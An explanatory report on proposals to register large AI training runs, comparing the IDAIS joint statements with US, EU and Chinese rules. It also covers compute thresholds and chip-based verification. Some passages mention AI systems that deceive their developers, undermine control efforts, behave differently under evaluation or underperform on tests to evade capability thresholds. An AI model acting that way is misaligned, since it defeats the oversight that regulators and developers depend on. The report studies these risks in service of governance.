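# Registering AI training runs: joint Chinese–Western scientist statements compared with US, EU and Chinese rules

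## Training runs, compute thresholds and the scientists' dialogues

Under proposals to register AI training runs, developers would tell a government about the largest models they train, and the government would keep a record of them. Leading Chinese and Western computer scientists have included versions of this idea in joint statements since October 2023, when they held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The United States and the European Union have made rules that require developers to disclose large models, and China already had a filing system for algorithms when the scientists first met. The statements and the laws often use the same words for quite different duties, which can make them seem to agree more than they do.

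### What a training run is, and who can see it

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values by running a piece of text through the model, measuring how badly the model predicted it, adjusting the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, and repeating this with the next piece. A training run is one such computation from beginning to end. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual length of a leading run at two to four months. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B.

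A computation that size needs a very large building, and anyone can buy satellite images of one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that analysts can use such images to identify the main halls, substations and rows of backup generators, and to track the pace of construction. The images do not show the chips inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses more doubt about the method, including whether satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres at all.

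Electricity use is of limited help in detecting training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts and cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, so the load alone does not identify an AI site. Even at a known AI site, the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one. Training repeats the same cycle of steps, which creates a regular pattern in power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter could in principle detect this pattern, but a government would first have to know which sites to monitor and have access to suitable readings.

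When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company's billing records show how many it had and for how long. But Erben and colleagues point out that the cloud company and the developer may be the same firm, that a determined developer can split its work among several providers, and that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where EU regulators have little reach. So in practice, a government learns of a training run when the developer or its supplier reports it.

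### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two decimal numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip. Its top speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

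For today's language models, a short formula gives the total without any access to the machines. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens:

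C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in the parts of the model that relate each token to the others in a long text. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, N should include only the active ones.

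One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reach, typically 20 to 60 per cent. If the developer in the example has 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes about 17 days. The same cluster would need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10^26. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, so a regulator who asks for both estimates can roughly check for honest mistakes, but has much less protection against a developer who falsifies both.

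Experts and lawmakers differ on which computation to count towards the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the total also includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

### Why regulators reach for compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 FLOP; President Biden signed it in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The example model falls below both thresholds. A capability threshold instead depends on what a model can do or what its developer expects it to do.

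Developers can estimate a training run's compute from their plans before the run starts. Capability is closer to what governments worry about, but it can't be tested until the model exists. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough parameter count one to three months before training begins, and a high-confidence estimate of total compute by the time it commits its chips, a few days to two weeks before the start. After training, it can measure the actual compute from its own logs.

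A high compute threshold is also attractive because compute is expensive, so the threshold covers the few companies that can afford the largest runs and leaves out most university groups and small firms. These companies also tend to build the frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, though each law draws the line differently. More compute has generally produced more capable models, although better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and to base decisions about safeguards on later tests.

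### Five duties that are easy to confuse

A compute threshold has legal force only if a law attaches a duty to it. Writers on AI policy often call quite different duties "registration".

| Duty | Who must act | When | Can the authority refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | The developer | Before a fixed point, such as public release | No, but it can penalise a missing entry |
| Notification | The developer | Once, when a model crosses a threshold or the developer learns that it will | No, but it can dispute the developer's account of the model |
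| Reporting requirement | The developer or the owner of a computing cluster | Repeatedly, for as long as the duty lasts | No |
| Filing (*bei'an*, 备案) | The company that offers an algorithm or AI service | Around the launch of the service | On paper it checks documents; in practice it can hold up some launches |
| Licensing | Whoever wants to carry out the activity | Before starting | Yes |

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest design for a register. Developers would enter each qualifying model in a national database before releasing it, with details such as its size, training compute and test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The proposal explicitly rules out licensing, so the government could not reject a properly completed entry. It would enforce registration through fines proportional to turnover and by requiring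 other businesses to check that a model is registered before using it, which would make an unregistered model hard to sell. Because the duty to register applies only to models being released, a company could train a model for internal use without entering it, and the register could therefore miss some training runs.

Registration and licensing can coexist, as they do in other industries. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, companies register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year. Substances of high concern also need special authorisation.

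The AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. The provider can argue that the model should not be classified as a "systemic risk". If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps the classification and the safety duties that come with it, but the rejection does not in itself stop the training.

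Executive Order 14110 required more information, on an ongoing basis. Companies had to tell the government about current or planned training above the threshold, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Heim and Koessler call the first of these a duty to "notify", an example of how the terms for these duties vary. A separate duty covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, regardless of their use.

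China's filing rules apply to services offered to the public, so training a model in private does not trigger them. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must file within ten working days of launch. For chatbots and similar products, the process is more like prior approval, because the regulator expects a safety assessment first and a company cannot safely launch until its filing is complete.

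### The dialogues

Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum organises IDAIS. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped to develop the first meeting before they set up the organisation. The forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and later became an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). It takes no money from corporate AI labs.

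Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five dialogues to date: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The Oxford meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house nearby. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its own AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards. Each dialogue produced a joint statement. Registration comes up in, or soon after, three of the first four and is absent from the fifth. In Beijing and Shanghai the scientists also presented their text to senior Chinese officials. By the organisers' own account, the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic.

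Diplomats call this sort of meeting a Track II dialogue, in which people from different countries discuss policy without negotiating for their governments. The separation from government is not strict; for instance, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement. Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957, and says Pugwash influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

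IDAIS is not the only Track II dialogue on AI. In Brookings' 2026 podcast episode *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in another, on AI and national security, so that dialogue began well before the first IDAIS meeting. Governments also talk directly. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts would be "notification" in yet another sense, and would not cover training runs.

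The dialogues may have originated the idea of registering large models, carried it from one country to another, or repeated what was already in circulation. A timeline can rule out borrowing from a later text, but it can't do much more to settle the question. The first IDAIS statement is dated 31 October 2023, one day after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Neither text is likely to have prompted the other in a day, but both could easily have drawn on the same earlier papers. Similarly, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield co-wrote *AI Model Registries*, a proposal published in September 2024, the same month she signed the Venice statement, which called for "model registration". Knowing which appeared first would reveal very little about where the idea came from. Better evidence would be a shared threshold, shared distinctive wording, or a drafter who names a source.

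## What the joint statements asked for, 2023 to 2026

### Oxford, October 2023

The first dialogue ran from 18 to 20 October 2023. More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Ya-Qin Zhang founded, and some of them signed a joint statement. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the statement in English and Chinese on 31 October, with nineteen signatories. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, dates the meeting itself to 31 October, which seems to be a mistake.

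In a single sentence, the signatories called for compulsory registration by anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a "capability threshold", including open-source copies and derivatives. Registration was meant to give governments a view of emerging risks that they lacked at the time.

Read literally, that covers a great many people. If one company trains a model, another sells access to it, and a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, all three would have to register the same model. Anyone who downloads an open model and adjusts its parameters would also have to register, because the result is a derivative. The signatories probably meant something narrower, but they did not say who should register a model when several parties develop, sell or use it, and a law would have to specify that.

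The signatories also did not specify which ability would set the threshold or how to test for it. Since a model cannot be tested before it exists, a developer would have to register its creation either after training or beforehand, based on a forecast of its abilities. The signatories also wanted developers to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside evaluations and after deployment. Those predictions might have served as the forecast, but the signatories did not link them to registration.

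The statement covers compute only indirectly, through a recommendation that governments monitor large data centres. The signatories gave no minimum size or monitoring method. Governments would need information from inside the data centres, but the signatories did not specify who would have to supply it.

For the most advanced models, the signatories went well beyond registration. They wanted governments to define red lines, limits that no AI system may cross, and developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system would stay within them, both during training and before deployment. A regulator who has to be satisfied can presumably also refuse, which would make this a form of licensing. The Chinese text is more explicit, requiring developers to prove that a system will stay within the red lines to obtain the regulator's approval (批准). In the press release, Russell said that developers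 who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

For "registration", the Chinese text uses 注册 (*zhuce*), the ordinary word for registering a company or a trademark, rather than *bei'an*, the name of China's existing filing procedure. The Chinese signatories may well have wanted something different from that procedure, since it does not cover training runs. But the word choice is weak evidence of this, because a translator working from the English would probably have chosen 注册 anyway.

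### Beijing, March 2024

The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second dialogue on 10 and 11 March 2024, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This time, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) spelled out five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers and regulators about how able or likely it is to do any of these.

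The Beijing statement proposes registration as its first specific measure for enforcing its red lines. It calls on governments to "immediately" set up domestic registration for "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". The earlier Oxford statement and the later Venice and London statements set no compute threshold.

Because the Beijing wording mentions both training runs and compute, which developers can estimate from their plans, it would allow a government to learn about a large model in advance, as Oxford's would not. But it does not require advance notice. "Immediately" refers to when governments should create the register, and the wording does not specify whether a developer must register a run before, during or after it.

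The signatories gave no number for the compute threshold, although President Biden's executive order had set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP more than four months earlier. The threshold determines which companies have to register. For example, a two-month training run on 10,000 H100 chips would exceed 10^25 FLOP but not 10^26, so it would have to be registered only under the lower threshold.

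The word "or" is ambiguous. It could mean that a model must be registered if it passes either threshold, or that each country may choose which measure to use. Perhaps the most workable reading is that the compute threshold applies to training runs and the capability threshold to finished models, but this is a guess about what the drafters meant.

The purpose of registration also grew, from visibility in the Oxford statement to visibility plus "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" in the Beijing statement. Registration alone cannot stop a model from being distributed or run, so these levers would have to be further powers, such as an order to withdraw a registered model, but the Beijing statement describes none. The only sanction it mentions applies to countries, which would lose access to global markets if an international audit found that their rules fell short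 of global standards.

The Beijing statement omits the parts of the Oxford demand that covered open-source copies, registration of sale or use, and monitoring of data centres. The resulting proposal is narrower and more practical, and concentrates on the few organisations that train the largest models. The organisers' list of signatories includes people from such organisations, among them Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

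### The paper by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others

Some of the same scientists also asked for registration in a separate paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton (another Turing Award winner) and other experts released it on 24 October 2023, a few days after the Oxford meeting and a week before the Oxford statement came out. Common Dreams, a US news site, reported that the paper had two dozen authors and came with a policy supplement. *Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024, between the Beijing and Venice dialogues.

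In the first version of their paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked regulators to require "model registration", without further detail, alongside whistleblower protections, incident reporting and the monitoring of supercomputer use. The revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), kept the rest of the list but asked for "registration of key information" about frontier systems and their datasets throughout their life cycle.

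The longer wording describes a different duty. A developer can register a model once, but registering information throughout a system's life means updating the entry as the system changes, which is closer to a reporting requirement. The revised version is also the only one of these texts to address what an entry should contain, and the dialogue statements never mention registering datasets. "Key information" is still vague enough that a regulator could include or exclude training compute.

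Bengio and colleagues were also more definite than the dialogue statements about when outside scrutiny should begin. They objected to policies that only require companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before deployment. They wanted external auditors to have full access from the start of a model's development, and governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

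Some of this is missing or weaker in a Chinese translation published by Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management. The translation calls for regulators to compulsorily record (记录) key information on frontier systems, but that sentence omits whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Later, "license" is translated as 管理 ("manage"). This is only one translation and may simply be loose, but an official who read only the Chinese would see a milder proposal than the one in *Science*.

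### Venice, September 2024

By the third dialogue, held from 5 to 8 September 2024, registration had become one of several proposed measures. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body to bring together the AI safety authorities of different countries. The body would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, "including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". The statement does not define a tripwire, but it is presumably a warning sign that sets off an agreed response.

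In Oxford and Beijing, the scientists had asked each government to set up registration at home. In Venice, they said only that the international community "should consider" having governments commit to one another to do so. As in Beijing, states that did not comply would risk losing market access. The Venice statement proposes no penalty for a developer that fails to register.

The Venice statement also dropped the threshold for registration. Its "early-warning thresholds" apply to testing. A model whose abilities suggest that it may be close to a red line would need rigorous assurance, while a model below that level would need only limited tests. If even the weaker models need some testing, the authorities would have to know about them too, so the register might include models well below the frontier, though nothing in the text confirms this.

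In a passage on verification research, the scientists hoped that new methods might one day let states check each other's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". States would make these declarations to one another, much as governments declare their weapons stocks under arms control treaties. The statement does not say how large a run must be to count as significant. A state can declare only the runs it knows about, so the idea depends on some working form of domestic registration or reporting. The scientists suggested checking declarations through independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail and mechanisms built into AI chips.

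The later statement also kept something close to licensing from the Oxford statement. It said states "could require" independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before any further training or deployment of models above the early-warning thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

The details that a lawmaker would need are mostly missing from all four texts that ask for registration:

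| Text | Threshold | When to register | Content of the entry | Recipient | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Capability; no ability named | Not stated | Not stated | Governments; no agency named | Not stated |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Compute or capability; no figure | Not stated | Not stated | National governments; no agency named | None for developers; countries could lose market access |
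| *Science* paper, May 2024 | "Frontier" systems; no figure | Throughout the life cycle | "Key information" on systems and datasets | Regulators | Not stated |
| Venice, September 2024 | None for registration | Not stated | Not stated | Domestic safety authorities, by implication | None for developers; countries could lose market access |

The statements are general partly because they have to be short and partly because people from rival countries find general wording easier to sign. But the Venice statement is more than twice as long as the Oxford one and contains less about registration, while it goes into some detail on safety cases and verification. By then the scientists were evidently more interested in whether developers could prove a model was safe than in how a government would keep a list of models.

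### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference there, and focused on deception by AI systems. According to the organisers' summary, the scientists called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that other countries can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Safety assurance would include mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring before and after deployment. As in the Venice proposal, an international body would coordinate standards and verification.

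Neither the summary nor Concordia AI's account of the meeting, *Special Edition* (2025), mentions registration. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, took part in the meeting and signed the statement. Registration was no longer one of the main demands, but the full statement may still include it, since a summary can leave out minor items and Concordia AI remarks that much of the statement echoes the earlier ones.

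Concordia AI points out that the earlier statements placed the dangers mostly in the future. In Shanghai, however, the scientists wrote that "some AI systems today" show the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The full text of its statement appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), dated 27 May. The statement is about attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI. The scientists expected such people, even those with minimal resources, to gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. The statement contains no proposal to register models or training runs, set a compute threshold or monitor data centres.

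The scientists still asked for thresholds, but only for cyber capabilities. They wanted governments and developers to jointly set "frontier cyber capability thresholds that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release". The delay would give those who run important software time to fix the weaknesses a model has found. The scientists thought this especially important for models whose parameters anyone can download, since a developer can't recall them after release. They wanted a "legal compact" to make the arrangement binding, because voluntary commitments alone would not be enough. "Compact" could mean a treaty, a contract between governments and companies, or something else, and the Chinese term (法律契约) doesn't make clear which.

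For biology, the scientists proposed tiers of oversight modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Authorities would get early access to evaluate systems that might substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In both fields, the scientists wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models, and they said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

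The London cyber threshold would involve the government much later than a Beijing-style register, which could record a run before training starts. The threshold takes effect when a developer has a finished model and wants to release it, so a model that a company keeps for its own use might never trigger it. The statement also leaves open how an authority would find out that a model is ready for testing. The authority would have to rely on the developer to come forward or on another law that requires notice.

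The London statement's one proposal for tracking people is that developers of the models most capable of cyberattacks should control access, for instance by verifying users' identities, and watch for misuse. Companies would then know who was using these models, whereas the Oxford signatories had wanted governments to know which powerful models existed.

On other points, the London statement is as incomplete as the earlier ones. It does not specify how capable a model must be to cross the cyber threshold, how long a release may be delayed, who decides if a government and a developer disagree, or what happens to a developer that releases a model anyway.

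### Why compute and registration dropped out

The scientists began with capability in Oxford, added compute as an alternative in Beijing and had dropped it again by Venice, so the series was not a steady move from compute to capability. Neither the Venice nor the London statement gives a reason why compute appeared only once or why registration gradually disappeared.

The best-documented argument for capability thresholds is in the *Science* paper, which Bengio, Yao and Zhang all signed. Bengio and colleagues wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on such a rule, because the strict requirements apply only if AI reaches those milestones. The paper was published four months before the Venice statement, so it could have influenced it, but its argument is about regulation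 in general, not how any statement was drafted.

The same paper estimates that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. This counts against fixed compute thresholds, though the paper does not use the estimate that way. If that rate held for the two and a half years between the Oxford and London meetings, the compute needed for a given level of ability would have fallen by a factor of 2.5^2.5, or about ten. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 would have taken about 10^25 in April 2026. A government that left its threshold at 10^26 would no longer be notified of models as capable as those it originally meant to cover.

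Capability thresholds had also become easier to use. In October 2023 there was little agreement on how to test for dangerous abilities. By July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a framework with Concordia AI that set red lines and early-warning indicators for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An accompanying report evaluated 18 large models against them. This may have made the scientists more confident in capability thresholds, but that is an inference from the dates.

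A more political explanation may be that a threshold counted in FLOP draws attention to who has the chips, an uncomfortable subject for a joint Chinese and Western text because of American controls on AI chip exports. However, none of the statements or accounts of the meetings mentions this, and the scientists did agree on a compute threshold in Beijing, where the discomfort would probably have been greatest.

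Registration probably disappeared for a simpler reason, which is that the organisers chose a different subject for each meeting and the later subjects had less to do with it. The Shanghai meeting was about AI systems that deceive their makers, and a register would not show whether a model does that. The London meeting was about people who misuse models that are already available. The scientists there expected serious damage within a year, and controls on release and access could take effect in that time. The subjects are on record, but their link to registration is an inference. It is only partly convincing, because an authority that wants to test models before release still needs to know which models exist.

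The earlier texts suggest that giving up compute thresholds has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that an advanced system might behave differently when it is being evaluated. The Shanghai signatories believed that some systems were already undermining their developers' safety efforts. A model that performs below its real ability in a test could fall below a capability threshold, but its training compute would still appear in the developer's logs and the cloud company's bills.

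## Registration proposals that came before the first statement

Between March and September 2023, researchers and politicians in the United States and Europe published at least five texts about tracking large AI models or the computation used to train them. Three would have required developers to register. One includes registration as a necessary part of regulation but barely describes it, and the earliest covers how an inspector could check a developer's account of how it trained a model.

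### Checking a declared training run

In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, worked out a system that a government might use to verify what companies, or other governments, do with their AI chips. His paper is called *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model). The first rule on its list of those the system could enforce is a requirement to report large training runs. Shavit (2023) also had in mind bans on some runs and advance approval for others.

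The system works because a chip used in a training run always holds some of the model's current parameters in memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause it briefly and copy those parameters to the owner's storage. The software would also compute a hash of the copy (a short code that in practice only those exact parameters produce) and store the hash where the owner can't change it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in fake parameters just beforehand.

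The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and versions of the model saved during training. For each hash on a chip, the developer would have to give the inspector a matching transcript, hashed to protect trade secrets. The two sides would then check that training as the transcript describes produces the recorded parameters. To pass off a large run as a small one, a developer would have to invent a false transcript that ends in the same parameters. Shavit left several technical problems to later research, including how to rule this out.

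Inspectors would physically examine a random sample of chips, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The government would have to know who owns which chips, so the scheme needs a register of chips even if there is no register of models. Shavit thought a chip register was feasible because so few companies make the most advanced chips.

The size of the sample follows from simple probability. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that. Parameters copied before the run crossed the threshold prove nothing, so only the second 10^25 FLOP leaves evidence. Doing that much in 30 days takes at least 3,900 chips at top speed, or 3.9 per cent of the company's total. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips will have made at least one. That leaves evidence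 on a share q of about 3.7 per cent of all the company's chips. The chance that an inspector examines s chips and finds nothing is:

(1 − q)^s

To bring that chance down to 10 per cent, the inspector needs to examine about 62 chips a month. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit estimated that catching a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year among the same 100,000 chips. Catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors by Shavit's estimate, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

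In practice, the scheme would leave out many chips. Many already sold lack the necessary security features. Chips used for training also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell the two apart. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and a guarantee would cover only those whose owners let the inspector monitor them.

Shavit's paper is less relevant to the Oxford statement than to the Venice idea of checking declared training runs with mechanisms built into chips. Shavit also lists the "algorithm registry" of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, among existing rules on AI. So at least one Western author in this field knew of the Chinese filing system before the dialogues began.

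### Two designs for a register

The closest precedent for the Oxford demand is *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an essay that the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published on 12 July 2023. In it, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) urged governments to set up national registries and described in some detail how one might work in the United States. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then Carnegie's president, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

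Their threshold would combine a model's size, measured in parameters or training compute, with its capabilities. They wanted it "near and slightly above" the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would have to describe each qualifying model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. The descriptions would go in confidence to a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Hadfield and colleagues thought that existing laws, such as export controls, might allow the government to start without new legislation.

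Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal. Much of the enforcement would therefore come through customers, as in the later proposal by McKernon and colleagues. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties including, at a minimum, removal from the register.

Hadfield and colleagues did not specify when a developer would have to register. They wanted governments to know who was training the most advanced models, but the ban covers only deploying and using them. It is therefore unclear whether a company would have to register a model before training it, or what would happen if it never offered the model to anyone. All three of them contributed to the McKernon proposal, under which developers would register models before release.

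The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its negotiating position on the law, included a very different register. Members adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The register covered every "foundation model", with no minimum for compute or ability. The position defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many distinct tasks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

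Before putting such a model on the market or into service, the provider would have to register it in a public EU database. The entry would cover the model's data sources, abilities, limitations, foreseeable risks and test results, along with the computing power and time used for training. These requirements are far more specific than anything in the scientists' statements. A reader who also knew the type of chip could use the computing power and training time to make a rough estimate of training compute by the hardware method.

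Hadfield and colleagues criticised the Parliament's plan on two grounds. They thought some commercial details deserved protection, which a public database would not give. They also wanted a registry without other duties, at least at first, whereas the Parliament attached registration to a long list of requirements on risk reduction, data quality, energy use and documentation.

Under another clause in the Parliament's text, a new AI Office would issue guidelines on the threshold for "a large training run" and "record and monitor known instances". The clause does not require developers to report their runs, and "known instances" suggests that the office would list only those it happened to learn about. The final Act instead requires developers to notify the Commission of the largest models.

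### Registration as part of licensing

Also in July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) named "registration and reporting requirements" as one of three building blocks for regulating the most capable models. The others were a process for setting safety standards and ways to make developers comply with them. The paper has 24 authors, including Hadfield and Shavit as well as staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but according to a note in the paper, not every author endorsed every claim.

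The paper is a weaker precedent for registration than that phrase in its abstract suggests. Anderljung and colleagues' section on how regulators could get information covers voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection, but not a register. A footnote suggests 10^26 FLOP as an amount of compute that would probably exceed that used for any model trained by then, and so might identify the next generation. President Biden's executive order used the same figure that October.

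Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing at much greater length. A developer might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one, since someone could steal a model before its release or the company could use it internally without releasing it. One of their examples is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. With these controls, the program looks much more like licensing than like the Carnegie registry.

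They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and were possibly excessive for the models of 2023. Hadfield and colleagues preferred to start with registration because nobody outside the companies knew enough to write good licence conditions. A registry would give officials basic facts and some expertise, and disclosure and audits might then be enough. They also pointed out that existing laws prohibited many of the worst uses.

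In early September 2023, two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, released a less cautious proposal, a framework for a future AI law. According to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies developing sophisticated models, or models for high-risk situations, would have to register with an independent oversight body. Registering was probably a step in applying for permission, although the requirement sounds like the Carnegie proposal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the heading of this part as "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body", and the law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the body could also audit companies seeking licences.

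The senators' framework set no compute threshold. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes their two examples, GPT-4 and facial recognition. Facial recognition needs only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training compute, so the framework would have applied to many developers that a register of frontier models would not cover. The framework was only an outline. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a legal blog.

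### Objections and the authors' replies

One worry about registration is that it leads to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" if the public and policymakers came to want licences, but thought it might also be enough by itself.

Hadfield and colleagues' proposal is closer to licensing than they acknowledged, since a developer removed from the register could no longer legally offer its model to anyone. Anderljung and colleagues mention a similar power in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its shares. The proposal still differs from licensing in an important way, because the registry could remove a developer for poor or dishonest disclosure but not because it considered a model too dangerous.

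Another objection is that regulation protects large companies from new competitors, which find it harder to bear the costs. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that this can happen even when regulators are competent. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and ways to keep regulators from becoming too close to the industry, such as rotating officials between roles and making them wait before taking jobs at companies they had regulated. These suggestions are sensible but general, and some of the paper's authors worked for companies that stood to benefit. The objection seems much stronger against licensing than against a simple register, since filling in a form would add little to the cost of training a model beyond GPT-4.

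For open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, the burden depends on how the registration rules are designed. To protect open-source software, which it said contributed €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's economy, the Parliament exempted most open-source AI components. But it explicitly applied the foundation model rules, including registration, to models under free and open-source licences. Those rules had no size threshold, so they could have reached a university group with a small model. It is less clear whether they would have covered someone who posted a model on a public repository without charging, because the preamble says that this should not count as placing the model on the market.

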